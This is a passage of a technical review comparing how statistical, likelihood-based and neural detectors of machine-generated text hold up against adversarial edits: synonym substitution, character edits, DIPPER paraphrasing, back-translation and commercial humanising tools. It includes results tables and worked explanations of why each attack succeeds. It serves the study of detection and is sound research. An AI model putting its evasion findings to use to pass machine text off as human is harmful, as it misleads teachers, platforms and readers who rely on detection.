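Each list went into a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that learns one weight per feature and adds up the weighted features:

$$s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i+b$$

It labels the text as machine-written if $s$ is positive and as human-written if $s$ is negative. The training texts were web pages written by humans and output from a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters.

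Crothers and colleagues then used two existing attack programs to try to reverse the classifiers' decisions. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, and DeepWordBug adds, drops or swaps characters. Both have access to the classifier's confidence, though not its weights, so they can keep the edits that move it toward the wrong answer. Because these attacks are slow, the team ran them on a sample of 200 human and machine texts, trying to make the machine texts pass as human and the human texts pass as machine-written.

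| Features | Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct verdicts reversed | ΔMAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Words | 0.780 | 0.030 | 96.2% | −0.0115 |
| Statistical | Words | 0.705 | 0.595 | 15.6% | −0.0947 |
| Combined | Words | 0.810 | 0.585 | 27.8% | −0.0364 |
| RoBERTa | Characters | 0.780 | 0.300 | 61.5% | – |
| Statistical | Characters | 0.705 | 0.680 | 3.5% | – |
| Combined | Characters | 0.810 | 0.745 | 8.0% | – |

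On 200 texts, these rates mean that word replacement reversed 150 of the RoBERTa detector's 156 correct classifications, but only 22 of the statistical detector's 141. The combined detector classified two fewer texts correctly than the statistical one under word replacement, and 13 more under character edits.

The last column, ΔMAUVE, measures damage to the text. MAUVE scores how closely a collection of machine texts resembles a collection of human ones, and it tends to agree with people's judgements of quality. Crothers and colleagues computed it for the machine texts on which TextFooler had succeeded, before and after the attack, and ΔMAUVE is the difference. Successful attacks on the statistical detector lowered the score about eight times as much as successful attacks on the RoBERTa detector. Fooling the statistical detector therefore seemed to require more damage to the text, which a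 human reader would be more likely to notice. In one attacked text, protests were due to "adopt place" and the Affordable Care Act had become a "Bill".

The ΔMAUVE figure for the statistical detector is unreliable because it comes from at most 22 texts. Crothers and colleagues could not compute one for DeepWordBug because that attack succeeded too rarely.

### How far the result reaches

The gap in accuracy is too large to be chance, but it applies to a narrow comparison. The statistical detector gave the most weight to the two readability formulas, followed by the Zipf measures, and very little to clichés, idioms and archaisms. Readability is an unusually hard target for a program that replaces one word with another. The Flesch index is

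$$206.835-1.015\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}-84.6\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Replacing words one for one doesn't change the number of words per sentence. A text of 200 words, 10 sentences and 300 syllables has a Flesch reading ease score of 59.6. Replacing a two-syllable word with a three-syllable one lowers the score by 0.4, so lowering it by ten points would take about 24 such replacements. Splitting or joining sentences might have changed the score much more, but Crothers and colleagues did not try an attack that did this.

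None of the ten features was a token probability, so the experiment provides no evidence about log-likelihood. It also predates DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars.

The RoBERTa detector was also a weak example of a neural detector. Its embeddings came from a public model not trained for detection, and only the classifier on top learned from labelled texts. Crothers and colleagues point out that such features do not show the best accuracy a neural detector can reach. On unedited text from the 355-million-parameter GPT-2, the RoBERTa features gave an accuracy of 77%, far below the roughly 95% that OpenAI's fine-tuned RoBERTa reached on the largest GPT-2. Crothers and colleagues also tested other embeddings on unedited text, and one reached 83%, but they tested only RoBERTa's against attacks.

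All the attacked machine texts came from GPT-2. On unedited GPT-3 text, accuracy was 0.585 for the statistical features, 0.566 for RoBERTa's and 0.603 for the combination, against 0.5 for guessing. Both models are now many generations old. Resistance to editing matters little when a detector can barely recognise a newer model's output, because it has little accuracy to lose.

### How the claim spread

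In their survey of the same year, Crothers and colleagues repeated the finding cautiously. They wrote that relying on neural features alone "may make adversarial attacks more straightforward", and suggested running several kinds of detector in parallel so that an attacker would have to evade all of them. They also cautioned that programs that tag parts of speech or work out what a pronoun refers to are now usually neural networks, so a feature-based detector that uses them may inherit their weaknesses, which makes the contrast between the families less sharp.

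The survey discusses zero-shot detection with GPT-2 under neural language models, whereas more recent papers often use "statistical" for zero-shot scores such as Fast-DetectGPT's. Detectors based on token probabilities seem to have acquired the reputation for robustness of those based on counted features because they now share the label, although the 2022 experiment tested only counted features.

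In *Modeling the Attack*, for example, Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025) credit zero-shot detectors with "broad, generalizable robustness". They reason that predictability and curvature are general properties of language-model output, whereas a trained detector learns patterns specific to particular models. But their results show that this robustness does not extend to edits. At a 1% false-positive rate, Binoculars, a zero-shot detector, caught 86% of unedited machine texts, but 14% after a mix of character edits, 7% after a mix of word edits and 0.5% after a mix of sentence-level edits such as paraphrasing. ModernBERT, a neural detector, still caught 59%, 53% and 49% after the same edits.

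The comparison favours ModernBERT, because Teja and colleagues had trained it on the same kinds of attack. The percentages are also rough, because only a tenth of the 1,087 human texts, about 109, were held out for testing. But the AUROC scores follow the same pattern. Under the sentence-level edits, Binoculars fell from 0.985 to 0.553, close to guessing, while ModernBERT scored 0.921. Teja and colleagues also did not test the claim about unfamiliar models, because all 13 generators appeared in both the training and the test data.

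The 2022 experiment did test counted features, but later evidence of their robustness is mixed. Ochab, Matias and colleagues (2025), in *StylOch at PAN*, note that in a 2024 detection contest a support vector machine using weighted word frequencies beat all the neural baselines and most of the neural entries. They attribute this mainly to its robustness to disguised text. Their own 2025 entry used several thousand frequencies of words, parts of speech and grammatical relations, and they trained it on more than 500,000 texts. Its AUROC was 0.958 on ordinary test texts and 0.884 on disguised ones, and its F1 score fell from 0.91 to 0.75. Robustness evidently varies a lot among feature-based detectors. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) also suggests that some sets of features may be inherently more robust than others.

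### Papers that found the opposite

*Stumbling Blocks* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024), the broadest early comparison, found neural detectors more robust than statistical ones. It applied 12 attacks at several strengths to news-style texts, mostly generated by GPT-J. The table gives each detector family's average AUROC after an attack as a percentage of its AUROC on unedited text.

| Attack | Likelihood-based | Neural |
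|---|---|---|
| Character edits | 52% | 77% |
| Synonyms and paraphrasing | 62% | 92% |
| Changes to the prompt | 91% | 98% |
| Interference during generation | 33% | 92% |
| Average | 60% | 90% |

Percentages of AUROC are hard to interpret because a detector that guesses at random still scores 0.5. Converted back to AUROC, the averages are about 0.47 for the likelihood-based detectors, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.79 for the neural ones. Differences in performance on clean text explain little of this gap. Log-rank fell from 0.87 on clean text to about 0.43, while the larger of two OpenAI detectors fell from 0.89 to about 0.81.

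The likelihood-based detectors did worse than the neural ones even though Wang and colleagues used the generator as the scoring model, an advantage these detectors would rarely have in practice. However, the study predates most work on Binoculars and includes neither it nor Fast-DetectGPT. The neural detectors also varied widely. OpenAI's smaller detector kept 37% of its AUROC under character edits, less than the likelihood-based detectors kept on average.

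Other papers agree in part. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) found that trained detectors generally did better than likelihood-based ones. Shill and Nandi also got unfavorable results for likelihood-based detectors in their synonym test, and they advise against generalizing a robustness result from one family of detectors to another. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that a RoBERTa detector's scores usually stayed high after another model had rewritten machine texts to sound more human. But the same detector flagged 76.3% of formal human texts at its default threshold, so its high scores on rewritten text are weak evidence that it detects machine-generated text well.

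Some recent papers describe different weaknesses in neural and statistical detectors. Yao, Kou and colleagues (2025) write in *OSTAR* that fine-tuned classifiers overfit to superficial features, while statistical methods have rigid decision boundaries that an adaptive attacker can exploit.

### Training data and unfamiliar generators

The most common argument for likelihood-based detectors is that they have no labelled training set to overfit. One of Wang and colleagues' tests supports this well. When they reworded the prompts given to GPT-J, two neural detectors fell to AUROCs of about 0.40 and 0.23, well below chance. One of these was a DeBERTa model they had trained on GPT-J's own output. Detectors based on average token probability and log-rank improved by about 5%. The neural detectors failed because they had been fitted to the kind of text GPT-J produced before the prompts changed.

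Evidence from other comparisons is less consistent. *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026) found a large gap between trained detectors' results on familiar and unfamiliar generators. Untrained methods such as DNA-GPT beat the trained detectors on essays and Reuters news but lost to them on DetectRL. In *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection*, the best untrained detector only matched a trained one on essays and did notably worse on DetectRL.

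The argument doesn't apply to feature-based detectors, which learn from labelled examples. Crothers and colleagues note in their survey that some features transfer poorly between generators and sampling methods. The argument also gives little reason to expect robustness to edits. A detector that needs no labelled examples avoids one cause of failure on new kinds of text, but its score can still change when someone replaces words.

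A related argument, that machine text is predictable whichever model wrote it, fails for some models in Shill and Nandi's results on unedited text. Binoculars had a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on ChatGPT's output but only 0.430 on plain samples from MPT, an older open model. That gap of 0.570 is three times the loss from the attack that hurt Binoculars most. The neural detector RADAR had a smaller gap, 0.374, between the generators it detected best and worst. The difficult cases were older base models with plain sampling, so a study limited to chat models would probably miss them.

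### Averages and extreme values

Another argument is that a score averaged over a whole text changes little when a few words change. Similarly, in *Triospect*, Bao, Rong and colleagues (2026) present a detector that scores summaries and other rewrites of a text, and they expect small variations in the rewrites to have little effect because the scores are statistical.

This is true of small variations in different directions, since these largely cancel out. It is less true of edits that all push the same way. If an edit changes $k$ of the $L$ terms in an average, each by at most $R$, the average moves by at most

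$$\frac{k\times R}{L}$$

$R$ is perhaps two or three for syllables per word, but it can exceed ten for log-probabilities, because a token's log-probability drops by 10.8 when its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.00001. Five such drops would eliminate the margin of 50 that the 100-token machine text had in the earlier example. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, where texts averaged about 120 tokens, two to six character edits per text made most detectors perform worse than chance.

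Wang and colleagues also tested this explanation. Typos had lowered the AUROC of one version of DetectGPT from 0.85 to 0.27. It recovered to 0.60 when they left the least probable tokens out of the calculation, so a few extreme values had caused much of the damage. *T-Detect* (2025) found a similar pattern in attacked texts. Their scores had heavy tails, meaning that extreme values were more common than in the bell curve that earlier curvature detectors assumed. The averaging argument therefore holds for readability, where each word can contribute only a little, but not for token probabilities.

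### Dense features and feedback

The remaining argument concerns the neural side. A classifier with many inputs gives an attacker many ways to change its score. In the linear classifier above, shifting every input by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the most harmful direction changes the score by

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|$$

If the weights are of similar size, this sum grows with the number of inputs $d$, so 1,024 tiny shifts can add up to a large one. An attacker can't set the embedding's numbers directly, but replacing a word changes nearly all of them, and a program can try many synonyms and keep the one that best helps the text evade detection. Many replacements change little in the ten statistical features besides the syllable counts, which gives the program little opportunity to change the detector's result.

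This fits the 96% and 16% success rates in the 2022 experiment, but the number of inputs can't be the whole explanation. The combined detector used all 1,024 of RoBERTa's numbers as well as the ten statistical features, yet word replacement reversed only 28% of its correct verdicts. The weight the classifier gives each input must matter too.

The argument also depends on the attacker seeing how the detector responds. Crothers and colleagues' attacks had this feedback, whereas Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker with no access to the detector. Under character edits, the average AUROC of two of the four neural detectors Wang and colleagues tested rose slightly. An edit chosen without feedback changes a neural detector's inputs in a more or less arbitrary direction, which may do little harm. A likelihood-based detector is easier to fool without feedback, because almost any unexpected word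 makes a text look more human.

This difference and the different features the two studies tested probably explain much of their disagreement. A neural detector may cope well with edits that aren't meant to evade it, yet fail against someone who checks its score for each draft, which anyone can do with a free public detector.

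## What does paraphrasing do to each family?

Paraphrasing rewrites whole sentences while roughly keeping their meaning, so it can change everything a detector measures, including token probabilities, sentence lengths and the patterns a neural network has learned to recognize. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) introduced DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter model that paraphrases paragraphs. They trained it on pairs of English translations, each pair from the same foreign novel. Its settings control how many words it changes and how much it reorders the text.

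Krishna and colleagues had GPT-2 XL continue Wikipedia passages for 300 tokens and set each detector's threshold at a 1% false-positive rate. DetectGPT caught 70.3% of the texts before paraphrasing, 28.7% after DIPPER paraphrased them at its mildest setting, and 4.6% after it did so at its strongest. About 94% of the rewrites at the strongest setting kept their meaning, according to an automatic measure.

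Paraphrasing hurt the neural detectors in the same test much less, but they also caught fewer texts to begin with. The detection rate of OpenAI's 2023 text classifier fell from 21.6% to 14.8%. The rate for RankGen, a neural scoring model from earlier work by Krishna's group, rose from 13.5% to 28.5%. DetectGPT's 70.3% before paraphrasing was also unusually high. It caught 14.3% of unedited Wikipedia continuations by another model, OPT-13B, and none of GPT-3.5's at that threshold.

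### DIPPER against newer detectors

Shill and Nandi tested nine detectors on the DIPPER paraphrases in RAID. AUROC rose for five detectors, but all nine caught fewer machine-generated texts at a 1% false-positive rate. The table gives both one-sided and two-sided AUROCs. Lastde is a likelihood-based detector that treats the token probabilities as a time series.

| Detector | AUROC, clean | AUROC, one-sided | AUROC, two-sided | Machine texts caught, clean | Machine texts caught, paraphrased | Paraphrased human texts flagged |
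|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 0.935 | 0.81 | 74% | 68% | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.828 | 0.913 | 0.73 | 69% | 59% | 20% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 0.763 | 0.907 | 0.74 | 58% | 53% | 15% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 0.725 | 0.849 | 0.66 | 38% | 26% | 7% |
| Lastde | 0.840 | 0.814 | 0.73 | 41% | 18% | 1% |
| Log-likelihood | 0.752 | 0.693 | 0.67 | 21% | 6% | 0% |
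| Log-rank | 0.771 | 0.708 | 0.68 | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| RADAR (neural) | 0.874 | 0.857 | 0.79 | 24% | 21% | 3% |
| RoBERTa (neural) | 0.724 | 0.814 | 0.65 | 23% | 19% | 7% |

The results differ more within the likelihood-based family than between the two families. Log-likelihood and log-rank lost about 70% of their detections, and Lastde lost more than half. Binoculars lost 8%, less than RADAR (about 12%) or RoBERTa (about 17%). Binoculars also caught over three times as many paraphrased texts as either neural detector.

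Binoculars also has a higher false positive rate on human writing that has been paraphrased. If a school received equal numbers of human and machine texts, all of them paraphrased, Binoculars would flag 68% of the machine texts and 14% of the human ones. About one in six flagged texts would have a human author, compared with about one in ninety if the texts were unaltered. Whether these count as errors depends on what the school wants to detect, because a person supplied the ideas and the first draft, but DIPPER produced most of the final wording.

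In Shill and Nandi's tests on DetectRL, however, five of the nine detectors caught more texts after DIPPER paraphrasing than before. Binoculars' detection rate rose from 73% to 78% and RADAR's from 41% to 55%, but they also flagged 8% and 12% of the paraphrased human texts, respectively. Detection therefore fell across all nine detectors only on RAID, while false positives rose on both benchmarks.

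By contrast, translating texts into Chinese and back cut the share of machine texts that Binoculars flagged from 73% to 9%, and log-likelihood's share from 42% to 1%. RADAR's share barely changed, from 41% to 43%, but it also flagged 37% of the back-translated human texts, so its steady rate on machine texts doesn't show that it is robust. With both classes translated, RADAR's AUROC was 0.55, close to guessing, while Binoculars scored 0.76 and log-likelihood 0.85. RADAR seems to have reacted to the translation itself. The likelihood-based detectors still ranked most machine texts above most human ones, but nearly all the scores had dropped below the threshold.

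### Why a paraphraser leaves its own trace

A paraphraser is itself a language model that picks each word from its own probabilities, so its output tends to have the predictable wording that likelihood-based detectors flag. Shill and Nandi conclude that DIPPER replaces the generator's signature with its own. They also cite *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, in which rewriting texts in another style raised Binoculars' AUROC from 0.79 to 0.92.

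A simple model shows how this can raise some scores and lower others. Suppose that a paraphraser's output typically scores $P$, and that a rewritten text keeps a fraction $a$ of the original's distance from $P$:

$$S'=P+a(S-P)$$

Suppose the average human text scores 0 and the average machine text scores 1, with $P=0.8$, $a=0.4$ and a detection threshold of 1.1. Paraphrasing lowers a machine text's score from 1.5 to 1.08, so the detector misses it. It raises another machine text's score from 0 to 0.48, which is still below the threshold but now above most unedited human texts. The first change lowers the detection rate and the second raises AUROC. Paraphrasing also raises an average human text from 0 to 0.48, so the second machine text doesn't move up relative to human texts if they are paraphrased too. Real paraphrasing also adds random variation, which blurs the remaining difference between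 human and machine scores.

The model may also explain why the choice of generators matters. RAID includes older generators with plain sampling, whose output Binoculars often ranks as more human than human writing. A paraphraser's more predictable wording can improve detection most on texts like these. DetectRL's machine texts come from chat models whose output Binoculars already detected well, so AUROC had little room to rise and went from 0.96 to 0.97.

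Paraphrasing hurts plain log-likelihood more because the paraphrased text is still somewhat less predictable than the original. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used OPT-13B to measure the perplexity of its own text. One round of paraphrasing with DIPPER raised the perplexity from 5.2 to 7.7, which lowers the mean log-likelihood by $\ln(7.7/5.2)\approx 0.39$ per token. In the earlier 100-token example, that would reduce the machine text's margin of 50 by 39. If rewording makes the text harder to predict in general, the baselines in Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT move too, which cancels part of the loss. This would explain the gap within the family, although Shill and Nandi did not test it directly.

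### Rewriting meant to sound human

DIPPER was trained only to reword text. Humanising tools, which people use to make machine text sound human, harm detection more. For their *Triospect* paper, Bao and colleagues built the Humanize-16K benchmark from 8,000 human texts (student essays, scientific introductions, fiction and news), 4,000 machine texts and 4,000 humanised ones. The machine texts came from six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the humanised texts, hired editors produced 250 and three commercial tools produced 765. Language models wrote the rest, about three quarters, following prompts to vary the wording or copy the style of a human text.

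| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after | Caught at 1% FPR before | Caught at 1% FPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity | 0.764 | 0.647 | 0% | 4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.913 | 0.627 | 81% | 31% |
| Binoculars | 0.916 | 0.629 | 83% | 30% |
| ImBD (trained scoring model) | 0.962 | 0.821 | 85% | 34% |
| RADAR (neural) | 0.838 | 0.729 | 5% | 3% |
| RoBERTa (neural) | 0.664 | 0.560 | 8% | 0% |

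The neural detectors lost less AUROC than Binoculars. RADAR fell by 0.109 and RoBERTa by 0.104, compared with 0.287 for Binoculars. RADAR also finished with a higher AUROC than Binoculars, at 0.729 against 0.629. At the strict threshold, however, Binoculars still caught just under a third of the humanised texts, ten times as many as RADAR. By the approximation used earlier for AUROC, the texts that Binoculars missed scored higher than a human text only about 47% of the time, so it could not tell them from human writing.

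ImBD did best on both measures after the attack, probably because its training included similar rewriting. Even so, its detection rate fell by more than half.

Bao and colleagues identify commercial tools as the main threat, and report that their baseline detector still recognised most of the texts edited by people, even though the editors had changed more than half of each text. But commercial tools can't account for the whole drop in AUROC, because they produced only 19% of the humanised texts. If Fast-DetectGPT had ranked all of the commercial tools' texts below every human text, and kept its earlier AUROC of 0.913 on the others, its overall AUROC would have been about 0.74. It was 0.627, so the prompted rewrites must have lowered it considerably too.

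The comparison is one-sided, so it doesn't estimate how often a detector would flag a person who used the same tools. Rewriting tuned against a particular detector can reduce detection even further. Shill and Nandi cite one case in which the average detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell to 0.1%.

### A test that includes counted features

Few paraphrasing studies include a feature-based detector. *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various Machine-Generated Text Detection Methods* (Shportko and Verbitsky, 2025) compared one with Binoculars and a fine-tuned RoBERTa. It was a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) that used five features counted from the text: average word length, lexical diversity, punctuation frequency, spread of sentence lengths and the share of very common words such as "the". A commercial humanising tool rewrote the machine texts.

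| Detector | F1, clean set | F1, paraphrased set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.750 | 0.553 | 0.196 |
| RoBERTa | 0.759 | 0.659 | 0.099 |
| Counted features | 0.721 | 0.668 | 0.053 |
| All three combined | 0.806 | 0.672 | 0.135 |

In Shportko and Verbitsky's figures, paraphrasing lowered RoBERTa's performance about half as much as it lowered that of Binoculars, though they write that RoBERTa showed "almost no degradation". They also conclude that paraphrasing hurts the best detectors most, and the drops for Binoculars and the combinations that include it fit that pattern.

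However, the two columns of scores come from different sets of texts. The clean set had about 73,000 texts, while the paraphrased set had 201 rewritten machine texts and 201 human ones. F1 depends on the share of machine texts, so part of each drop may come from the change in that share.

A detector that flagged every text in the paraphrased set would have an F1 of 0.667. The counted features scored 0.668 and RoBERTa 0.659, so there is no evidence here that either could still tell human and machine texts apart. Binoculars may have scored lower because it missed many machine texts while flagging few human texts, but F1 alone can't show whether it did. None of the differences between detectors on the paraphrased set was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study is therefore good evidence that a commercial tool can weaken Binoculars, but only weak evidence that counted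 features or RoBERTa resist it.

### Neural detectors that lose accuracy or flag almost everything

A neural detector fine-tuned on a large and varied corpus can still perform much worse on paraphrased text. Shen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MAGE, a collection of 437,000 texts from ten domains and 27 generators. RoBERTa's AUROC fell from 0.982 on ordinary test texts to 0.782 on a set that GPT-3.5 had paraphrased. The AUROC of Longformer, a neural detector that can read texts eight times as long, fell from 0.990 to 0.750.

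The paraphrased set also introduced new topics and a new generator, GPT-4, so 0.982 is the wrong baseline for measuring the effect of paraphrasing. On the same topics and generator without paraphrasing, RoBERTa scored 0.969 and Longformer 0.940, so paraphrasing itself lowered each score by about 0.19.

The benchmark also labels paraphrased human texts as machine-written. A detector that still scored these texts as human would be penalised here but rewarded in Shill and Nandi's two-sided test. Some of the drop may therefore come from how the benchmark labels paraphrased human texts, and the overall AUROC doesn't show how much.

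In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, a RoBERTa detector still gave machine texts high scores after they were rewritten, but this isn't evidence of robustness, because the detector also flagged 76.3% of formal human texts. After the language model Mistral-7B rewrote the machine texts three times, their average score fell only from 0.9999 to 0.949, and 95% stayed above the default threshold of 0.5. A detector that flags most formal writing will still flag most machine text after a rewrite, because the rewrite usually leaves it formal.

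Raising the threshold to 0.9999 eliminated the false positives, but the detector then caught only 1.2% of machine texts. The average score after rewriting, 0.949, is also well below that threshold, so the small drop in the average could matter a great deal to someone who sets a strict threshold to protect human writers. The paper also reports an AUROC of 1.000 in every domain, including scientific abstracts. That would normally mean that some threshold separated the classes almost perfectly, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that no single threshold worked well.

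The paper's explanation is that rewriting made the texts more diverse, and that RoBERTa tends to classify diverse texts as machine-written. The share of distinct verbs rose from 0.77 to 0.92, compared with 0.57 in human texts. But the rewritten texts averaged 18 verbs each, while the machine texts in the same comparison averaged 50 and the human texts 62. Shorter texts have less room to repeat words, so at least some of the increase comes from length.

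### What repeated paraphrasing adds

Sadasivan and colleagues also tested repeated paraphrasing. Llama-2-13B wrote news texts, and the smaller Llama-2-7B paraphrased them up to five times, each time starting from its previous version. The table gives the share of texts each detector caught at a 1% false-positive rate. The last four detectors are neural.

| Detector | Before | After one round | After five rounds |
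|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 99% | 65% | 48% |
| Log-rank | 98% | 56% | 39% |
| DetectGPT, ten altered copies | 61% | 20% | 6% |
| OpenAI's larger RoBERTa | 65% | 60% | 52% |
| OpenAI's smaller RoBERTa | 67% | 40% | 30% |
| Longformer | 77% | 48% | 43% |
| MAGE detector | 46% | 41% | 42% |

Most of the drop in detection performance came in the first round. Log-likelihood lost 34 points in that round and 17 in the next four combined. This fits the idea that once a text has taken on the paraphraser's style, further rounds mostly replace the paraphraser's wording with similar wording.

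The larger RoBERTa and the MAGE detector changed least, but the smaller RoBERTa, also a neural detector, lost more than half its detections. Log-likelihood still outperformed every neural detector except the larger RoBERTa after paraphrasing, despite its larger drop. Sadasivan and colleagues suggest that the neural detectors may look more robust than they are because their training data included some of the human texts in the test. MAGE's training data, for example, contains passages from the same news collection. A detector trained on the test's human texts can keep its false positives low on them, but it would lose this advantage with unfamiliar writers.

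*PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025) tested repeated paraphrasing on single sentences, with Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the original machine texts. After three rounds, Binoculars' AUROC fell from 0.579 to 0.428 and Fast-DetectGPT's from 0.665 to 0.568, while RADAR's barely changed, from 0.793 to 0.797. The paper lists RADAR as a zero-shot detector, but it is trained, so this result favours neural detectors. Both likelihood-based detectors were already weak on unedited sentences, probably because one sentence contains too few tokens for a reliable average.

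RADAR's stability has two limits. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught only about 6% of the machine sentences, before and after paraphrasing. And when Zha and colleagues tested how well detectors separate paraphrased human sentences from paraphrased machine ones, RADAR's AUROC was 0.633, while Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT were at chance. Much of what RADAR detects in the easier test therefore seems to be whether a model has rewritten the text. No detector could reliably distinguish one round of paraphrasing from three.

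### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that paraphrasing exposes a limit that no detector, statistical or neural, can overcome. Their argument uses the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is the largest difference, over all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a machine text falls in the set and the probability that a human text does. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap.

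The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate $t$ by at most TV:

$$\text{TPR}(t)\le \min(t+\text{TV},\,1)$$

Taking the area under this upper limit gives a bound on AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC}\le\int_0^{1-\text{TV}}(t+\text{TV})\,dt+\text{TV}=\frac12+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above $0.5+0.1-0.005=0.595$, and at a 1% false-positive rate none can catch more than 11% of machine texts. A detector can catch 90% at that rate only if TV is at least 0.89.

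The bound is a theorem, so the dispute is about how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as models improve. They found this in a small artificial language and, by a rough estimate, across four sizes of GPT-2. For the estimate, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups, which discards most of the information in a text. The assumption also fits chat models poorly, because they are trained more to give helpful answers than to imitate people. Fast-DetectGPT found ChatGPT's text easier to detect than the older GPT-3's.

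The theorem doesn't imply that paraphrasing always helps an evader. Rewriting only the machine texts can move them closer to human writing or further from it, and DIPPER's effect on Binoculars' AUROC suggests that it moved them further. Putting both human and machine texts through the same paraphraser can never increase TV, by a standard result in information theory, so the best possible detector can't improve. A real detector might still improve because it isn't optimal, but none of Shill and Nandi's nine did.

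The main reply comes from Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They accept the bound but point out that someone checking a social media account can examine many posts at once. If the posts are independent and come from the same source, TV between whole collections approaches 1 as the number of posts $n$ grows:

$$\text{TV}_n=1-e^{-nI+o(n)}$$

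Here $I$ measures how easy the two distributions are to tell apart, and $o(n)$ is a term that becomes negligible relative to $n$. Suppose the only difference between human and machine posts is a phrase that appears in 55% of machine posts and 45% of human ones. TV for a single post is 0.1, and a detector that checks for the phrase has an AUROC of 0.55. Over 100 posts, the phrase appears in about 55 posts from a machine account and 45 from a human one, each with a standard deviation of about 5. A detector that counts these posts has an AUROC of about 0.92.

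Longer texts help for a similar reason, since each additional sentence gives a detector more evidence. The survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) reports an estimate that about 500 words should be enough even when TV is very small. But no single length can be enough in every case. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to $1/\text{TV}^2$, so if paraphrasing halves the TV of a single sample, a detector needs about four times as many.

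Their result also describes the best possible detector, which knows the exact probability of every text under both distributions. Real detectors approximate these probabilities, and if a paraphraser shifts all of an account's posts in the same direction, averaging more of them won't correct the error. The reply is strongest for accounts with hundreds of posts, but a teacher checking one short essay has no more samples to collect.

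## What does replacing words with synonyms do to each family?

Synonym substitution changes far less of a text than paraphrasing does, but it hurts most likelihood-based detectors more. It replaces individual words with less expected ones and leaves the rest of each sentence alone, whereas a paraphrasing model rewrites whole sentences in its own predictable wording.

Shill and Nandi tested nine detectors on RAID's synonym-substituted texts, in which about a fifth of the words differ from the original. The replacements come from BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and RAID's program selects them without using any detector. The table shows the share of machine texts caught at the threshold that flags 1% of clean human texts. It also shows the AUROC on clean text, with synonyms in the machine texts only (one-sided), and with synonyms in both machine and human texts (two-sided).

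| Detector | Caught, clean | Caught, synonyms | AUROC, clean | AUROC, one-sided | AUROC, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 30% | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 69% | 22% | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 58% | 23% | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 38% | 11% | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Lastde | 41% | 9% | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
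| Log-likelihood | 21% | 9% | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Log-rank | 23% | 9% | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| RADAR (neural) | 24% | 16% | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| RoBERTa (neural) | 23% | 17% | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The likelihood-based detectors lost between 57% and 78% of their detections. At the strict threshold, RADAR lost a third of its detections and RoBERTa about a quarter, so Shill and Nandi's description of the neural detectors as "nearly unaffected" is fair for AUROC but not for detection at that threshold. Binoculars still caught more texts after the attack (30%) than either neural detector caught before it.

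That ranking depends on the threshold. When Dugan and colleagues allowed a false-positive rate of 5% on RAID, synonyms lowered Binoculars' detection rate from 79.6% to 43.5% but RADAR's only from 70.9% to 67.5%. A school that accepts only one false accusation per hundred human texts would catch more of these edited texts with Binoculars.

*Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) also tested RAID's synonym attack. Binoculars missed 70% of the edited machine texts and Fast-DetectGPT missed 73%, close to Shill and Nandi's figures. The two detectors missed only 2% and 4% of the unedited machine texts, far fewer than in the other two studies, probably because these texts were easier to detect. The paper's own detector compares a text's perplexity before and after shuffling its sentences. It missed 3% of unedited machine texts and 32% of those with synonyms swapped in, its worst result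 on any of RAID's eleven attacks.

### Why changing a fifth of the words is enough

In the earlier 100-token example, the machine text has a mean log-probability of −2.0, the human text has a mean of −3.0, and the threshold is −2.5. Suppose a program replaces 20 words in each text, that each word is one token, and that the new words have an average log-probability of −6. The machine text's original words were likely ones, with an average of −1.5, so each replacement costs 4.5. The human text's original words were already less predictable, with an average of −4, so each replacement costs only 2. The new means are:

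$$\text{machine: }-2.0-\frac{20\times 4.5}{100}=-2.9$$

$$\text{human: }-3.0-\frac{20\times 2}{100}=-3.4$$

The machine text falls below the threshold and passes as human. The human text was already below it and moves further away.

A loss of 4.5 means the new word is about 90 times less likely than the old one. In practice, some of the loss falls on neighbouring words. When an attack program in the 2022 experiment by Crothers and colleagues changed "take place" to "adopt place", the change also made "place" harder to predict, because few writers put it after "adopt".

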